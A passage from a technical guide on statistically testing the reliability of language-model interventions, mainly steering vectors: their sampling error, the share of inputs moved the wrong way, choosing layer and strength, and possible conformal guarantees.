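3. **Let the model write complete answers.** Include paraphrases, negated questions, true-or-false questions and prompts with other text in front. Count an answer as correct only if the rest of it doesn't contradict the new fact.
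4. **Compare confidence with accuracy on paraphrases.** Report the two averages separately, and resample whole facts to get the intervals.
5. **Sample several answers to each paraphrase.** Subtract the sampling noise before attributing any variation to the wording. Run the same test with the new fact in the prompt of the unedited model, to see how much instability comes from the fact itself.
6. **Test unedited facts against conflicting documents.** Compare the risk-coverage area with that of noise matched on size, and of noise matched on both exam score and perplexity if possible.
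7. **Repeat the whole sequence with the edits in different orders.** Three orders are enough to reveal a serious problem, but an estimate of its average size needs more.

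## Estimating the reliability of steering vectors

There is a simple formula for the sampling error of an averaged steering vector, but not for that of a factual edit, because an optimiser chooses the change. The evidence on whether these vectors move each input in the intended direction is less encouraging.

### The vector as a sample mean

To build a vector by contrastive activation addition, the standard method, a researcher collects n pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair have the same prompt, but one ends with an answer that shows the behaviour and the other with an answer that doesn't. If dᵢ is the difference between the two texts' activations at the chosen layer, the steering vector is

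v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The steered model adds αv to its activations at that layer, where α is the strength. Doing this at every token position has the same effect as adding αv to the layer's bias, the constant added after its last matrix multiplication. This kind of steering is therefore equivalent to a parameter edit, with 4,096 numbers to estimate in a model such as Llama-2-7B. The equivalence fails if the researcher steers only some positions, as in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024), which added the vector only at the last token.

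If the pairs are independent, the covariance of v is the covariance of the differences divided by n. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of a related kind of vector used to explain classifiers also falls as 1/n. However, their n includes only the random comparison examples, and they hold the examples of the concept fixed, so a vector can look very stable by their measure even if it depends on only 50 photographs of the concept.

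A covariance table for 4,096 entries has nearly 17 million numbers, so a summary is more useful. Let μ be the average difference over the whole population of pairs, and let T be the total variance, the sum of the variances of all the entries. The error in v has an expected squared length of T/n. In thousands of dimensions this error is usually almost at right angles to μ, so by Pythagoras

cosine between v and μ ≈ 1 / √(1 + T/(n‖μ‖²))

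A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. If the variance ratio T/‖μ‖² is 20, the cosine is 0.91 with 100 pairs and 0.94 with 150. Nobody knows μ, and v tends to be longer than μ because the error adds length. Correcting for this gives a version that a researcher can compute from the pairs:

cosine ≈ √(1 − T/(n‖v‖²))

### How many pairs are enough

In a study published in February 2026, Braun measured how quickly steering vectors converge as more pairs are used to compute them. The study used a Llama-2 chat model and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from smaller subsets, using 25 random subsets of each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference vector was above 0.9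 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, which inflates the agreement. With a variance ratio of R, the expected cosine is about

√((1 + R/500) / (1 + R/n))

Even if the differences were pure noise with no common direction, vectors from subsets of 150 pairs would have a cosine of √(150/500), or 0.55, with the reference, because the reference includes the same pairs. This overlap inflates the cosine much less for realistic data. A dataset that just reached a cosine of 0.95 with the reference at 150 pairs would have an R of about 24. The 150-pair vector would then have a cosine of about 0.93 with the true direction and about 0.91 with a reference vector from 500 separate pairs. The 250 pairs that Braun used in later experiments would give a cosine of about 0.95 with the true direction, which is precise enough for most purposes.

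The formula doesn't allow for faulty pairs. Swapping the labels on a fifth of the pairs shrinks the average difference to 60% of its length but leaves its direction unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer et al., 2026) reports this pattern in experiments with 800 training pairs, where mislabelling shortened the vectors much more than it turned them. Retuning the steering strength can largely compensate for a shorter vector. Replacing some pairs with examples of a different behaviour did more harm, because it turned the vector towards that behaviour. A standard error would not reveal this turn, since a consistently wrong set of pairs can still give a precise average. An averaging method that gives less weight to outlying points removed most of the damage from these replacements, but was less dependable when the two behaviours had similar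 vectors.

### A precise vector with unreliable effects

Researchers usually measure the effect of steering on a multiple-choice question as the change in the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds by 1 on average over 500 test inputs, and the changes have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√500, or 0.09, so the 95% interval for the average effect runs from about 0.82 to 1.18. But if the changes follow a normal distribution, the vector lowers the log-odds on about 31% of inputs. Testing 50,000 inputs would narrow the interval to a tenth of its width, but the vector would still lower the log-odds on about 31% of them.

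The average and standard deviation also don't reliably tell the tester what share of inputs moved the wrong way. If 80% of inputs moved by +2 and 20% by −3, the average would still be 1 and the standard deviation 2, but only 20% would move the wrong way. If half moved by +3 and half by −1, the average and standard deviation would be the same, but the share would be 50%. The tester should therefore count the wrong-way inputs directly.

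Real steering vectors behave much like the invented one. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (May 2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found that about a third of test inputs moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 datasets, and from 29% to 43% across the seven training prompt formats they used to build the vectors. Even for the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way.

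Tan and colleagues drew attention to the variation in steering effects between inputs in 2024, when most studies reported only average effects. They found that one cause was a bias towards particular answer labels. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", although the training pairs contained equal numbers of each. This bias explained a large part of the variation for some behaviours, and the favoured label differed between behaviours.

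More training pairs would not solve this. To first order, the effect on input i is

α × (gᵢ · v)

where gᵢ is the gradient of that input's log-odds with respect to its activations. Extra pairs bring v closer to μ, but an input whose gradient points away from μ will still move the wrong way. The prompt formats provide a natural test. When the training prompts told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, without including an answer, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most datasets. These very stable vectors steered no more reliably than the others.

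A wrong-way change may be too small to matter. A fall in log-odds from 5.0 to 4.9 counts as one, although the answer stays the same, so testers should also report how many answers flip in each direction. In open-ended text, random word choice can make an input appear to move the wrong way when steering had the intended effect. If steering raised every input's expected score by 1, but sampling gave each measured change a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of inputs would appear to move the wrong way. Sampling several answers per input, with and without steering, lets the tester estimate this noise and allow for it.

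### What predicts success

Steering adds the same vector v to every input, so it should work best when the individual differences dᵢ point in roughly the same direction. Braun and colleagues measure this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each dᵢ and v. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer inputs that steering shifted in the wrong direction.

Agreement and precision depend on the same variance ratio. With a ratio of 20, the cosine between a single difference and the true direction is about 1/√21, or 0.22. Braun also finds that vectors for more steerable datasets converge faster, but this adds little independent evidence for the earlier result because convergence depends on the same ratio.

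Agreement is useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but raising it isn't enough to improve steering. The instruction prompts raised agreement a lot without making steering more reliable. Every pair contrasted an instruction to show the behaviour with an instruction to avoid it, so the differences between paired prompts probably all included the effect of those instructions.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reported a result that seems to conflict with this. They steered a Llama model towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deceiving people, and had a language model score its open-ended answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between the average score and the separation of positive and negative training examples was only −0.045. They conclude that separation doesn't predict success, but with 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence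 interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- **Size and consistency.** Bas and Novak measured how far apart the two groups were. Doubling every difference would double that distance without changing directional agreement.
- **The measure itself.** They describe separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of training examples. The published regression slope implies that the separations varied by about as many units as the scores, which suggests the second meaning.
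- **The outcome.** They used the trait score after steering, whereas Braun and colleagues used the change that steering caused. A behaviour that the model already shows can score highly even if steering does nothing.

The discriminability index, d′, is a better measure of separation. It is the distance between the two groups' average training activations divided by the standard deviation within a group, both measured along the line through the two averages. Braun and colleagues found that it also predicts success in multiple-choice tests. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) extended it to open-ended text in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, where it worked well for choosing the layer to steer.

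They had less success at checking individual answers. After steering, they fed the answer back through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint its activations fell on. For three behaviours in multiple-choice tests, this almost perfectly matched whether the answer showed the behaviour. For two behaviours with low d′ it was close to useless, and in open-ended text the results were inconsistent. A high d′ is therefore a reason to try a layer, but the steered answers still need to be checked.

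### Choosing the layer and strength

The strength of a steering vector has to suit the behaviour it targets. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered answers covering 150 concepts and three small models. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because answers left out the concept when steering was weak and became incoherent when it was strong. The range of strengths that worked differed widely between concepts. Averaged over all the strengths tried, success rates were only 11% to 23%, though the best strength for a given concept would do better.

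In an example from Bas and Novak, vectors built from more data could be applied at higher strengths before the text broke down. This is likely because error makes up more of a vector built from fewer pairs, and raising the strength amplifies the error along with the useful part. By the variance formula, with a variance ratio of 20 and only 10 pairs, two thirds of the vector's squared length is error. A strength chosen for a small set of pairs may therefore be wrong for a larger one.

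The best setting's validation score overstates its accuracy because the search selects for high scores. Hundia and colleagues' full search tests 110 settings (22 layers at five strengths) on 50 validation questions. If every setting had a true accuracy of 80% and their scores were independent, the best would score about 93% on average. The real bias is smaller because all the settings answer the same questions. Under the same assumptions, searching only the three layers with the highest d′ reduces the expected best score to about 89%, and searching only the top layer reduces it to 86%. Choosing layers by d′ doesn't add to the bias because d′ is calculated from the training pairs, not the validation questions.

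The shorter searches also lost little performance. In multiple-choice tests, the top layer achieved a median of 83% of the full search's improvement, and the best of the top three achieved 97%. However, Llama's accuracy on the sycophancy test fell from 86% without steering to 82% at the selected setting. The test had only 50 questions, so this two-question difference doesn't establish whether steering helped or hurt.

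Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used larger samples and separate data for building, tuning and testing. The study's 56 cases covered four models and seven behaviours, each steered in both directions. Raj chose the layer by its effect on behaviour, then chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit. A strength met this limit only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within it. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new data.

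| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with any steering selected | Effect on behaviour confirmed | Accuracy limit also met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | Not listed | 43 (76.8%) |

Selection barely inflated the effects on behaviour, which averaged, on a probability scale, 0.125 on the tuning data and 0.124 on the test data. The accuracy limit failed to hold much more often, but the 37.5% doesn't mean that most of those settings were harmful. Suppose steering changes whether 4% of 1,500 answers are right, and is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is about half a point, so the lower bound stays within 1 point only about 61% of the time. A harmless setting would pass three such benchmarks only about 23% of the time. Raj acknowledges that the strictest limit is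 sensitive to sample size, so a provider who wants to enforce it needs more questions.

Settings that passed could still cause damage elsewhere. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on a mathematics test not used in the selection fell by 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and most of the individual falls could have been chance. The effects on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to open-ended text. There, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering hallucination in either direction increased hallucination.

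### A procedure for testing a vector

1. **Split the prompts into three sets before starting.** Use one to build the vector, one to choose the settings and one for the final test. Keep all versions of a prompt in the same set.
2. **Estimate the vector's precision.** Report the number of pairs and the estimated cosine with the true direction. To see how this affects behaviour, rebuild the vector from resampled pairs and measure how much its average effect varies.
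3. **Choose the layer and strength on the second set.** Include a strength of zero, so that the search can reject steering altogether.
4. **Fix the settings and run the final test once.** Report the average change, its confidence interval, the standard deviation between inputs and the wrong-way share. With 155 wrong-way inputs out of 500, the interval for that share is 27% to 35%. Report the results separately for each answer label.
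5. **Compare the vector with meaningless ones.** Raj randomly swapped the two texts within pairs and built vectors from the result. These had almost no average effect on the target behaviour, and neither did random vectors of the same length.
6. **Repeat the test with other prompt formats.** Braun and colleagues found cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors for the same behaviour built from different formats. Their average effects were similar, but they often worked on different inputs. Also test the vector under instructions that oppose it, because Tan and colleagues found that some vectors became much weaker when the prompt changed.

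The interval in step 4 applies to one fixed vector and setting. A claim about the whole method would need a full bootstrap of steps 2 to 4.

### Conformal guarantees for steering

A literature search in December 2026 found no conformal guarantee or formal certificate for activation steering. The closest methods from 2026 apply to other kinds of steering or to model selection in general.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a method for steering robots by rewording their written instructions. The method scores how much steering should help in each case and steers only when the score exceeds a conformal threshold, which is set using calibration cases where steering did harm. With a 10% error rate, the method steers in at most 10% of similar new cases where steering would do harm.

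The same rule could decide when to apply a steering vector. For example, if 31% of inputs would move the wrong way, and the rule lets through 10% of those and 60% of the others, about 7% of the steered inputs would move the wrong way. The guarantee covers only the 10%, so with a poor score the rule might also block nearly all the useful steering. Fan and colleagues' classifier could supply a score, since it predicts from an answer's first few tokens whether steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. Its accuracy on new concepts is only moderate, about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

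*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often a system intervenes in a model's choice of words. This method extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error. The standard version assumes that the error only rises or only falls as a setting increases. Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the method can fail arbitrarily badly otherwise. Steering strength breaks the assumption because success rises and then falls as strength increases. Angelopoulos offers a guarantee for such cases, but it depends on how stable the selection procedure is when the data change slightly.

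Testing the candidate settings in a fixed order avoids the assumption. *Available Guardrails* (2026) does this to certify when a model may answer and when it should abstain. For steering, a provider could use the tuning data to rank the strengths from most to least promising, then test them in that order on fresh inputs. A strength would pass if fewer than about 85 of 500 inputs moved the wrong way, which would establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 20%. The provider stops at the first failure and may use any strength that passed before it. Testing three layers this way would require dividing the 5% error rate by three.
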